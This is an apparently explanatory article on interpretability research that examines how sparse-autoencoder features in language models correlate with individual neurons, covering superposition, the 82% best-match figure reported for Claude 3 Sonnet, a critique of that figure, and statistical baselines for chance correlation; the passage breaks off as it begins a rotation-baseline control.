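# Correlation between features and neurons in language models, and what "no strongly correlated neuron" shows

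## Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers break a trained network into units and try to work out what each one does. The obvious unit in a language model is the neuron, which is part of the architecture. Since about 2023, many researchers have instead worked with features, which a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns from the model's internal activity.

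Features tend to be easier to interpret than neurons, but a sparse autoencoder might only be finding the neurons again. One way to check is to look for the neuron whose activity correlates best with a feature's. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. For 82% of the features they sampled, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or lower. How much this shows depends on what a neuron is, what a feature is, and what the 0.3 measures.

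### Neurons and the residual stream

Transformer language models keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word). Their layers alternate between attention blocks, which move information from one token's vector to another's, and MLP ("multilayer perceptron") blocks, which process each token's vector separately. Each block computes an output from the current vector and adds it to that vector, so at any depth the vector equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

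An MLP block multiplies the residual stream vector $x$ by a matrix of input weights, which gives a longer vector, and then applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry of that vector separately. A matrix of output weights brings the result back down to the size of the residual stream, and the block adds it in. Leaving out biases and the normalisation step that comes before the block:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x + W_{\text{out}}\,a$$

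A neuron is one entry of $a$, the hidden layer after the nonlinearity. The simplest choice of $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each neuron has its own row of $W_{\text{in}}$, which determines what activates it, and its own column of $W_{\text{out}}$, which is the vector it adds to the residual stream when active. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the first 25 blocks of a 50-layer model together contain 100 times as many.

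We look at single entries of $a$, rather than weighted mixtures of them, because the nonlinearity acts on each entry separately. Suppose the hidden layer has only two entries, and before the ReLU they are (1, −1). ReLU turns this into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result depends on the coordinates in which the architecture applies ReLU, and researchers call those coordinates a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mostly reserves the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis. It adds that a privileged basis only makes it sensible to ask whether an axis means something, and doesn't guarantee that it does.

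The residual stream has no such step. Blocks read from it and add to it through matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream, undo the rotation inside every matrix that touches it, and have the same model in different coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tested this with a random rotation on a model with a simplified normalisation step. The model's prediction error changed by much less than it varies between training runs from different random starts. In theory, then, coordinate 17 of the stream is no more likely to have a meaning than any other direction.

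In practice this is only approximately true. In a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 residual dimensions, the same three researchers found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that sometimes took extreme values. If the coordinates were arbitrary, a strong signal should spread thinly over all of them. The researchers ruled out the normalisation step and numerical rounding as causes, and provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam, a standard training algorithm. Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, so its behaviour depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, supports this explanation. Copies of a transformer that differed only by a rotation inside their attention heads stayed equivalent under plain gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam.

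### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Most neurons in language models don't represent a single thing. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small language model with one layer, a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 ReLU neurons. One of those neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so knowing that it is active on a token reveals little about the text.

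A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and such neurons are common in this model. One member of the team scored neurons and features for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the scorer could not even guess what it represented.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more underlying features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. An underlying feature is a property that the model itself represents, such as "this text is Korean". Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced superposition in a toy network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was only rarely active, the network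 kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

The scheme is useful as long as features are active so rarely that they seldom interfere with each other. If the corners are numbered 1 to 5 in order, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144. A feature's reading is the projection of the two numbers onto its direction. When only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, its reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31, and the far two are −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying a ReLU leaves only feature 1 above zero. When features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the same steps reduce to zero. Feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, has a reading of 0.62 and stays above zero, so the output is wrong for all three.

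The pentagon also shows how superposition makes an axis polysemantic. With corner 1 on the horizontal axis, the horizontal coordinate changes whenever any of the five features is active. A real MLP layer has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so it can fit very many directions that are nearly at right angles, with far smaller overlaps than in the pentagon.

A polysemantic neuron is not by itself proof of superposition, because neurons can become polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on for one context only, the model gets that context right and has to guess among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss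 is ln 2, about 0.69. The model therefore predicts better when the neuron responds to two contexts, even though no directions overlap. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which neurons usually activated one at a time, and those neurons were still polysemantic.

### The sparse autoencoder

If the superposition account is right, each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions from a large hidden set. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) make this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They call the hidden directions "ground truth" vectors and aim to learn a dictionary that contains a close match for each one.

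A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer whose only job is to rebuild the model's activation vector $x$ from a few active units. The first half, the encoder, computes an activation for each of its units:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The second half, the decoder, adds up one vector per unit, each in proportion to that unit's activation:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

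Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Together with the ReLU, the activity penalty leaves nearly all units at exactly zero on any given token. The penalty includes the length $\|d_i\|$ because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by making every $f_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ long, without becoming any sparser. Templeton and colleagues used this version. Bricken and colleagues prevented the same rescaling by fixing every $d_i$ at length 1.

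Each unit of the SAE is a feature. Its activation on a token is $f_i(x)$, multiplied by the length of $d_i$ if that length isn't 1. Each feature also has two directions, which are the same for every token. The SAE projects $x$ onto the encoder direction $e_i$ to detect the feature, and adds back the decoder direction $d_i$ when the feature is active. "Feature direction" usually means the decoder direction.

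Cunningham's team forced each feature's encoder and decoder directions to be the same, partly because one might expect them to match anyway and partly to save memory. This did no harm on residual stream data but some on MLP data. When training doesn't force the two directions to match, they differ. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). The likely reason is interference between features. In the original study, three features for different kinds of base64 strings, a way of writing binary data as text, had similar decoder directions, but their encoder directions tilted away from one another, which helps to keep each feature from activating on the others' tokens.

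An SAE's location in the model affects how its features can be compared with neurons. The one-layer study applied its SAE to the 512 neuron activations, so a feature's direction is a list of 512 weights, one for each neuron. Templeton's team applied theirs to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where the coordinates don't correspond to neurons, so they had to search the preceding layers for matching neurons. Their three SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active per token on average. In the smallest SAE, feature frequency (the share of tokens on which a feature is active) therefore averaged less than 3 in 10,000. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, so up to 35% may be unaccounted for.

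A learned feature may still not match an underlying one. In the one-layer model, a feature for Arabic script has high specificity, the term Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) uses for the chance that the concept is present when the feature is active. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. The feature's sensitivity, the chance that it is active when the concept is present, is lower. In a set of random examples, it stayed at zero on the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where a second Arabic feature was active instead. The SAE had divided what a person would call one property among several units.

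Other underlying features probably get no unit. Anthropic notes that Claude can answer questions about small coffee shops in San Francisco, but the 13 million features resolved by one SAE included only some of the city's neighbourhoods and none of these shops. Conversely, 292 of the 4,096 features in the main SAE of the one-layer study were active on fewer than one token in a million, and the researchers think such ultra-rare features are a by-product of training the SAE and correspond to nothing in the model.

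### Pearson correlation

To compare a feature with a neuron, researchers run the model over a large body of text and record both activations on every token. That gives two long columns of numbers, $f_t$ for the feature and $n_t$ for the neuron, with averages $\bar f$ and $\bar n$. The Pearson correlation between them is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (f_t - \bar f)(n_t - \bar n)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (f_t - \bar f)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (n_t - \bar n)^2}}$$

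The correlation runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means the two columns rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Here is the calculation for eight invented tokens, with a feature that is active only on Korean and a neuron much like the polysemantic one above. The feature's average activation is 1 and the neuron's is 2.

| Token comes from | Feature $f$ | Neuron $n$ | $f - \bar f$ | $n - \bar n$ | Product |
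|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | 0 | 5 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| HTTP request | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dialogue | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Dialogue | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Ordinary prose | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Ordinary prose | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Korean | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Korean | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The products add up to 12, and the squared deviations add up to 24 for the feature and 24 for the neuron, so $r = 12/24 = 0.5$. The neuron is active on every Korean token, but the correlation is only 0.5, mainly because of the neuron's activation on the citation. Tokens on which the feature is silent also affect the correlation. The two from ordinary prose, where both activations are below their averages, contribute a third of the sum of the products.

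Multiplying the neuron's column by ten would not change the correlation, because the formula divides out the scale. The formula also doesn't use any weights. It compares only activity across tokens, so any two units with these two columns would have the same correlation, however the model or the SAE had produced them. Comparing weights is a separate measurement, for instance taking the angle between a feature's decoder direction and the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream, and the two measurements can disagree. If hundreds of neurons push the stream along a feature's direction, the activity of any one of them may track the feature's only loosely. A neuron's activity may also rise and fall with a feature to which it contributes nothing, because the same passages of text activate both.

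## How researchers looked for a matching neuron, and what they reported

To find the neuron closest to a feature, researchers compute the feature's correlation with each neuron and keep the highest value, which is the feature's best-match correlation. Anthropic's interpretability team ran this search on the one-layer model in 2023 and on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

### Four features in the one-layer model

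The SAE in the one-layer study had 4,096 features, more than enough to copy each of the model's 512 neurons. Some neurons in some models respond to only one kind of thing, so Bricken and colleagues checked whether a feature had just copied a neuron of this kind. They tested four features whose subjects are easy to recognise from the characters alone: Arabic script, DNA sequences (long strings of A, C, G and T), base64 strings and Hebrew.

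The researchers examined the Arabic feature most closely. They first looked at the 20 text examples that activate each neuron most strongly. Only one neuron's examples included any Arabic: one was in Arabic, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic. But a neuron could still respond to Arabic at levels well below its maximum. The feature might also be based on a single neuron, even though its decoder direction gives weight to many, because some of those weights could serve only to cancel the unwanted part of that neuron's activity. To check for such a neuron, the researchers correlated the feature with every neuron over about 40 million tokens.

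The best match was neuron 489, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic makes up a small fraction of the text that activates it. The neuron makes many Russian and Korean tokens more likely, but its effect on Arabic tokens is only very slightly positive overall and negative for some. Bricken's team thinks the mixture makes sense as superposition because a passage is rarely in two languages at once, so a model can assign several languages to one neuron with little risk of confusing them.

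The other three features gave similar results. The study's text gives a number for the best match in only two of the four cases, and describes the Arabic feature's similarity to neuron 489 as "non-zero, but quite minimal".

| Feature | Best-matching neuron | Correlation with it | What activates that neuron | Feature's correlation with a character test | Feature's correlation with its counterpart in a second model |
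|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 489 | no number | Many non-English languages | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 67 | no number | Mostly text other than DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 470 | 0.18 | Base64, code, HTML labels, parts of URLs | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew | 489 | 0.10 | Many non-English languages | 0.55 | 0.92 |

Neuron 489 is the best match for both the Arabic and Hebrew features. These features respond to different scripts, so the neuron can't be identical to both, and its correlation of 0.1 with the Hebrew feature is too weak to call it a Hebrew neuron. Bricken's team also searched for any neuron with Hebrew characters among its top examples and found none. Neuron 470 is a closer match for the base64 feature, since it responds to base64 and makes base64 tokens somewhat more likely. But it has a larger effect on other tokens, such as filename endings. The team concluded that it probably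 helps represent the base64 feature but mostly does other things.

The character test in the table is a score that the team computed from the text alone, without using the model. It measures how much more probable a string is if it comes from, say, base64 than if it comes from the data as a whole. The base64 feature has a correlation of only 0.38 with the base64 test. The researchers attribute this mostly to the test being too broad, because it also gives high scores to hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. The base64 feature's correlation with neuron 470, at 0.18, is therefore nearly half its correlation with the base64 test.

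The four features correlate much more strongly with features from a second model than with neurons in their own. The team trained another transformer that differed from the first only in its random starting point, trained an SAE on it, and found the feature in that SAE that best matched each of the four. The correlations were between 0.85 and 0.92. The Hebrew feature had a correlation of 0.92 with its match, compared with 0.1 for the best single neuron in its own network. Across all the features in the main SAE, the median correlation with the best match in the second model was 0.72. When the team matched neurons across the two models in the same way, the median was 0.46.

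Another obvious way to pick the closest neuron is to take the one with the largest weight in the feature's decoder direction. Bricken's team tried this too but trusted it less, because in earlier experiments they had found rare cases where correlation turned up a neuron that looked similar to the feature and the decoder weights did not. They suggest this may be due to differences in scale between neurons. For example, suppose one neuron is at 0.2 when the feature is active and at 0 otherwise, while a second rises by 1 when the feature is active but also swings between 0 and 10 for unrelated reasons. To rebuild the activations, the decoder has to add five times as much to the second neuron, which therefore has the larger weight. The first neuron is the better match, and correlation picks it out because it divides out the scale. For the DNA feature, the two methods gave different neurons (67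 by correlation, 227 by weight), and neither was a DNA neuron.

Bricken's team allowed that some features might be aligned with a neuron, and wanted to establish only that at least some were not. Four examples are enough to show this, but too few to estimate how common neuron-aligned features are, especially since the researchers describe the four as cherry-picked for ease of analysis.

### The search in Claude 3 Sonnet

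Templeton and colleagues (2024) drew their features at random, so they could estimate how often a feature has a matching neuron. But their SAE was trained on the residual stream rather than on neuron activations, which changes what a match would mean.

In the one-layer study, a perfect match between a feature and a neuron would have meant that the SAE had passed one of its inputs straight through. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the neurons are upstream of the SAE's input, and a feature could simply be one neuron's contribution to the residual stream. Its decoder direction would then point along that neuron's output vector, and its activation would rise and fall with the neuron's. Templeton's team point out that training the SAE would not have been particularly useful if it had found features of this kind, because researchers could have found the same features by inspecting the neurons.

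A failure to find a match also means something different in Sonnet than in the one-layer study. Every feature in the one-layer study is a function of only the 512 neurons, so if no single neuron matches a feature, the SAE must have combined several. Sonnet's features are taken from the residual stream, which also contains the token's starting vector and the outputs of the attention blocks, so they need not come from neurons at all. For example, a feature that is active on one particular word might come directly from that word's starting vector. A low best-match correlation in Sonnet could therefore mean either that many neurons jointly produce the feature or that neurons contribute little to it.

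The neurons that jointly represent a feature may also sit in different layers. Templeton's team call this cross-layer superposition, and it was one reason they chose to study the residual stream, which collects the output of all the layers below. They also chose it because it is smaller than an MLP's hidden layer, and so takes less compute, and because they expected the middle of the model to contain interesting, abstract features.

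For a random subset of the features in their 1-million-feature SAE, the team searched all the preceding layers for the neuron most correlated with each feature. For 82% of the features, that neuron's correlation was 0.3 or smaller. The team concluded that the vast majority of features have no strongly correlated neuron, and described this as similar to the 2023 finding. The result dates from May 2024, and the same study appeared again on a preprint server in May 2026.

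The researchers also looked at visualisations of the best-matching neuron for each of a random set of features, and found almost no resemblance between what activates the feature and what activates the neuron. They found no strong correlation between the features and the coordinates of the residual stream either, though they give no number for this.

Inspecting the matched neurons gives in some ways better evidence than the 82% figure. It bears directly on whether a researcher who had studied only neurons would have found the same things, and it doesn't depend on the threshold for a strong correlation. But the team chose the features at random, which is a weakness because any features that are really neurons should be among the few with the highest correlations. A random set of 20 would contain three or four features with a best match above 0.3, and perhaps none near 1. Inspecting the 20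 features with the highest correlations would have been a harder test.

The search also stopped at the middle of the model. A neuron in the next layer up might respond to exactly one feature in the stream, and this method would miss it. Stopping there is reasonable if the question is where features come from, but it leaves open whether a feature has a matching neuron anywhere in the model.

### What the 82% leaves open

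The description of the search is one paragraph long and leaves out several details that would help to interpret the 82%. Anthropic also doesn't publish the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, for reasons of safety and competition.

The number of features in the sample is one of the less important missing details. An estimate of 82% would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points with 100 features and about 2.4 with 1,000, so a large majority would be at or below 0.3 in either case. About 2% of the features in this SAE were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and a feature that is always zero has no defined correlation with anything. It is unclear whether the team left these out, but they could change the figure by only a percentage point or two.

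The best match is the highest correlation among all the neurons searched, so it tends to be higher when there are more neurons. The number of tokens also matters because features are rarely active. An average feature in this SAE is active on fewer than 3 tokens in 10,000, so in a sample of 100,000 tokens it would be active on fewer than 30, and its correlation with any neuron would depend heavily on those few. The 2023 study used 40 million tokens. The 2024 study doesn't report how many it used.

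It is also unclear whether "most-correlated" means the highest correlation or the largest in absolute value. With ReLU neurons this would make little difference, because a neuron whose activation is never negative can hardly have a strong negative correlation with a rare feature. It would have to be active on almost every token and inactive only on the few where the feature is active. But many recent models use a kind of MLP block in which a neuron's activation can be strongly negative. A feature could then match a neuron's negative activations, and a search for the highest signed correlation would miss it. Anthropic hasn't said which kind of block Claude 3 Sonnet uses.

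The most serious gap is the missing distribution of correlations. We know only that 82% of the best matches are at or below 0.3 and 18% are above it. The 82% might be just under 0.3 or close to zero, and the 18% might be barely above 0.3 or include many features with a correlation of 0.9, which are practically neurons. Even the average best match could be anywhere from about 0.05 to about 0.43. A histogram would have shown where the correlations fall, including whether there is a separate cluster of features near 1.

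The figure also applies only to the smallest of the three SAEs. The study reports no best-match correlations for the two larger ones, which have features for rarer and more specific things.

### The objection that 0.3 is high

Robert Huben, whose team had trained SAEs the year before, thought the result suggested the opposite. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 3 June 2024 under the name Robert AIZI, Huben called the correlations "remarkably high" and was confused by the claim that there was no strongly correlated neuron.

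Huben based the argument on a simulation of one feature and about 240,000 neurons recorded on 100,000 tokens. A short program filled the columns with random numbers and took the highest correlation between the feature and any neuron, which never reached 0.02. A best match of 0.3 is at least fifteen times as high. Huben concluded that features are far more correlated with neurons than one would expect by chance, "even if they are not strongly correlated in an absolute sense", and invited readers to find a simple random process that gives 0.3 without putting a strong weight on individual neurons.

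The figure of 240,000 neurons appears to be a mistake. Huben's estimate assumes that Sonnet has the same shape as GPT-3, with 12,000 residual dimensions, four neurons per dimension in each layer, and 48 layers below the midpoint, which gives about 2.3 million neurons. The mistake hardly affects the argument, because the maximum of independent noise grows very slowly with the number of neurons. It rises from roughly 0.0145 for 240,000 neurons to 0.016 for 2.3 million.

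A second slip matters more for interpreting the result. Huben describes the correlations as "often near .3", but the reported figure shows only that 82% of the best matches are at or below 0.3, not how close they come to it. The other 18% of the sampled features exceed 0.3. If the sample is representative, that is about 190,000 features in this SAE alone, which supports Huben's argument better than "often near .3" does.

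Huben and Templeton's team largely use different standards. A correlation would have to be close to 1 to show that a feature is just a neuron, and 0.3 is far below that. To show that the two are related, the correlation only needs to be clearly higher than it would be for unrelated units, and 0.3 easily is if that baseline is 0.02. Both conclusions can be true. But 0.02 is too low a baseline, because it assumes that the feature and the neuron are independent, and two units that process the same text usually aren't. The neurons of the two separately trained one-layer models had no connection with each other, and their median best match was still 0.46.

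A commenter on the post agreed that 0.3 is a lot and was struck by the 18%. The commenter suggested, as a partial explanation, that some neurons are monosemantic (they respond to a single thing), so it makes sense for an SAE to find the same things. The one-layer study provides some support for this. Bricken's team mention that earlier Anthropic work had found neurons for base64, hexadecimal and all-capitals text in models with an activation function designed to make neurons more monosemantic. Their SAE found features for all three in an ordinary ReLU model. The same property can apparently have its own neuron in one model and be spread over many neurons in another.

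It's unclear whether monosemantic neurons account for all of the 18%. If Sonnet has about 2.3 million neurons below its midpoint, and each of the 190,000 features matched a different one, then one neuron in twelve would have a matching feature, which is conceivable. However, Templeton's team found that neurons in a random sample of 50 typically activated in multiple unrelated contexts. Several features can also match the same neuron, as neuron 489 shows. Without the distribution of correlations above 0.3, one can't tell clean matches from features that each account for a modest part of what a shared neuron does.

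The same commenter doubted the check against the coordinates of the residual stream. The commenter was sure that some features correlate very strongly with the few coordinates that take extreme values, unless Anthropic's training methods prevent such coordinates. Huben replied that this would make sense if Sonnet has them. The commenter's guess is plausible, since failing to reconstruct the largest coordinates would greatly increase an SAE's loss. It is also compatible with what Templeton's team reported. If 60 of the million features each followed one extreme coordinate, a random sample of 1,000 features would have only about a 6% chance of including any of them.

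### Later measurements

There is no known reply from Anthropic to Huben's objection, and no known repeat of the measurement on the SAEs that researchers have since trained on open models. The closest work is a study of transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but instead of rebuilding its own input, it uses a few active features at a time to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders: Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise* (2026) identifies a set of "neuron features", each paired with one neuron, and measures how well the neuron's activation predicts whether the feature is active.

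The measure is the AUC, the probability that the neuron's activation is higher on a random token where the feature is active than on a random token where it isn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The researchers counted a consistently lower activation as equally good, to allow for features that match the negative side of a neuron. The median AUC over the neuron features was at least 0.977. They also checked the reverse direction, from feature to neuron, in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. When a neuron feature was the most active feature on a token, its neuron had a median rank as low as 12 among the layer's neurons. For the 32nd most active feature, the median rank was about 250.

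So some learned features do follow single neurons closely, as Bricken's team had said was possible. This is consistent with the 82% figure. A transcoder is trained to reproduce the output of one MLP block, so its features are more likely to resemble that block's neurons than residual stream features are. The 0.977 is also a median over features already paired with a neuron, whereas Templeton's team sampled from all the features in their SAE.

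A neuron can also have a high AUC for a feature but a low Pearson correlation with it. For example, a feature might be active on 3 tokens in 10,000, and a neuron on all of those tokens and 3% of the others. If both are simply on or off, the AUC is 0.985 but the correlation is only 0.10. The correlation is low because, for every token on which both are active, there are about 100 on which only the neuron is active.

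## How much correlation to expect by chance

A best-match correlation is the highest of many correlations, so the fair comparison is with the highest of equally many chance correlations. If a feature is unrelated to every neuron and we record both on 100,000 tokens, the feature's correlation with a given neuron has about a 1 in 740 chance of exceeding 0.0095. Among 240,000 neurons, about 320 will exceed that value, and the best match is the highest of these. Statisticians call this spurious correlation. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) points out that, with a fixed number of samples, the highest correlation among unrelated variables can come close to 1 if there are enough variables.

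### Independent noise

The simplest benchmark treats every activation as independent random noise. Once the feature's column and the neuron's column are each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, their Pearson correlation is the average, over tokens, of the product of the two. If the columns are independent, each product also has mean 0 and variance 1, and the average of $n$ such products has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.0032 for 100,000 tokens.

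With many tokens, this average follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). The chance that a Gaussian value lies more than $z$ standard deviations above its mean shrinks roughly as $e^{-z^2/2}$. The highest of $N$ values therefore lies near the point where $N e^{-z^2/2} = 1$, which gives $z = \sqrt{2 \ln N}$. Multiplying by the standard deviation gives the benchmark:

$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n}}$$

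*Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) proves a more general result that also covers searches among variables correlated with one another.

For 240,000 neurons, $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ is 4.98, so the benchmark is 4.98 × 0.0032, or about 0.016. This is slightly too high because it uses a rough formula for the tail of the bell curve. A more careful calculation gives 0.0145. Both values are consistent with the simulation in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, where correlations never reached 0.02.

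Doubling the number of neurons raises the largest correlation expected by chance by only 3%, while quadrupling the number of tokens halves it. If the neurons were independent noise, finding a correlation of 0.3 on 100,000 tokens would require searching so many neurons that their count would have about 2,000 digits. On 275 tokens, 240,000 neurons would be enough.

### Related tokens and rare activity

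Tokens from the same document are not independent samples. A unit that responds to legal text may be active throughout a contract and inactive for the next fifty documents. In the extreme case where every unit keeps one value throughout each 500-token document, 100,000 tokens amount to only 200 independent samples, and the most correlated of 240,000 unrelated neurons would have a correlation above 0.3 by chance. Real units vary within a document, so the true effect is smaller, but it can still put the benchmark well above 0.016.

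Heavy-tailed activations, which are usually near zero and occasionally very large, can also raise the benchmark. Suppose the feature and every neuron are either on or off, and each is on for 30 of the 100,000 tokens. Each token that the feature shares with a neuron adds about 1/30 to their correlation. On average they share only 0.009 tokens, but among 240,000 neurons, about ten will share two tokens with the feature by chance. Their correlation with it is about 0.067, four times the Gaussian benchmark. This happens only when both the feature and the neurons are rarely active. If the neurons are active on a tenth of all tokens, the highest chance correlation is about 0.02.

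Both effects shrink as the sample grows. The one-layer study used about 40 million tokens, in 80,000 documents of 500 tokens each. Even if every unit were constant within a document, the benchmark for 240,000 neurons would be only 0.018. In Claude 3 Sonnet, chance could explain correlations near 0.3 only if Templeton's team used very few tokens.

### Shared activity

Measuring over more tokens doesn't remove correlations that come from shared inputs. All the units in a network process the same text, and much of their input comes from the same residual stream, so even units with unrelated weights will be somewhat correlated.

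A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the shared activity varies along a set of perpendicular directions, its principal axes, in such a way that the amounts along different axes are uncorrelated. The variance along axis $i$ is $\lambda_i$. Two units each read this activity through random weights, $u_i$ for one and $v_i$ for the other, all drawn independently from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is

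$$\sum_i \lambda_i u_i v_i$$

Over random draws of the weights, this has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$. Each unit's own variance is about $\sum_i \lambda_i$. Dividing the first by the second gives the typical size of the correlation:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}{\sum_i \lambda_i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{where} \quad d = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

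The quantity $d$ is the effective dimension of the activity, or participation ratio. It is 1,000 if the variance is equal along 1,000 axes and zero along the rest, and 1 if all the variance is along one axis.

The most strongly correlated of $N$ neurons then has a correlation of about $\sqrt{2 \ln N / d}$, where the effective dimension $d$ replaces the number of tokens in the earlier formula. A commenter on Huben's post guessed that Sonnet is about as large as the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose residual stream has 8,192 dimensions. If the activity used all of those dimensions equally, the highest correlation among 240,000 neurons would be about 0.055. If $d$ were 275, it would be about 0.3.

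Random projections with an effective dimension of 275 therefore meet Huben's challenge to find a simple random process that gives a correlation of 0.3, since every neuron's weights come from the same distribution. The exact number of neurons again matters little. With 2.3 million neurons instead of 240,000, an effective dimension of about 325 gives the same result. If so many of the 240,000 neurons were near-copies that only a tenth counted as separate candidates, the best match would fall by about 10%.

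### Measured effective dimensions

The effective dimension of Sonnet's activity is unknown, but researchers have measured it in small models. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained models with 70 to 250 million parameters and computed the effective dimension of the neuron activations in each MLP block. They got values between 10 and 80 using blocks with one to eight times as many neurons as the width of the residual stream. The table gives results for the common choice of four times the width. Its last column is a second measure, based on the entropy of the variances, that gives more weight to directions with little variance.

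| Model size | Neurons per block | Effective dimension $d$ | Entropy-based dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 2,048 | 13 | 338 |
| 130 million | 3,072 | 25 | 582 |
| 250 million | 3,072 | 29 | 717 |

The residual stream can have a similarly low effective dimension. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) found an effective dimension of roughly ten in the middle of a 12-layer model with 768 residual dimensions, and seventy or more at the last layer.

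These measurements seem to conflict with those of Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), who report in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that the residual stream and MLP outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and several other models use around 90% of the available dimensions, and attention outputs about 60%. But they first removed the most extreme activation vectors, and they used an entropy measure based on standard deviations, which a few dominant directions barely affect. If one direction has a variance of 100 and 999 others each have a variance of 1, their measure gives 986 dimensions, whereas $d$ is only 110. The relevant number for chance correlations is $d$, because two random projections that both pick up the dominant direction will be correlated however many weak directions there are.

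At an effective dimension this low, random projections correlate with neurons much more strongly than most of the sampled features in Sonnet do. The approximate formula breaks down at such low values (for $d = 10$ it gives a correlation above 1), but an exact calculation with equal variances gives a correlation with the best-matching neuron of about 0.5 at $d = 80$ and 0.95 at $d = 10$. For 82% of the sampled features in Sonnet, that correlation was 0.3 or lower. Either the effective dimension of Sonnet's activity is much higher than in these small models, or its features don't behave like random projections.

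An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all tokens, while a random projection of the residual stream is not. This sparsity can greatly lower the feature's correlation with such a projection. Suppose the shared activity were Gaussian, and the SAE's ReLU left a feature active on 3 tokens in 10,000. The feature would then have a correlation of only 0.05 with its own projection before the ReLU, so even a unit that read the same direction without the threshold would be almost uncorrelated with the feature. The random-projection model therefore shows that a correlation of 0.3 is possible without favoured neurons, but not that chance would give 0.3 for a typical SAE feature. Real activity isn't Gaussian, so finding the correlation expected by chance requires a control that uses the network's own activations.

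### The rotation baseline

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used a control of this kind when testing whether models that differ only in their random starting point learn the same neurons. They ran five such versions of GPT-2 medium, each with 98,304 neurons, on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four.

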